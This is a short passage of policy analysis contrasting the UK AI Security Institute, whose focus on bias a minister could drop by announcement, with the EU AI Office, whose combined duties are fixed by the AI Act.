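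Joint institutions can still make it easier for a politician to drop one of the two agendas. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, could remove bias from the AI Security Institute's focus with a press announcement because no law said what the institute had to study. The EU's AI Office has less freedom because the AI Act assigns its combined duties, and the Commission could not cancel the Act's rules on high-risk systems by renaming the office.
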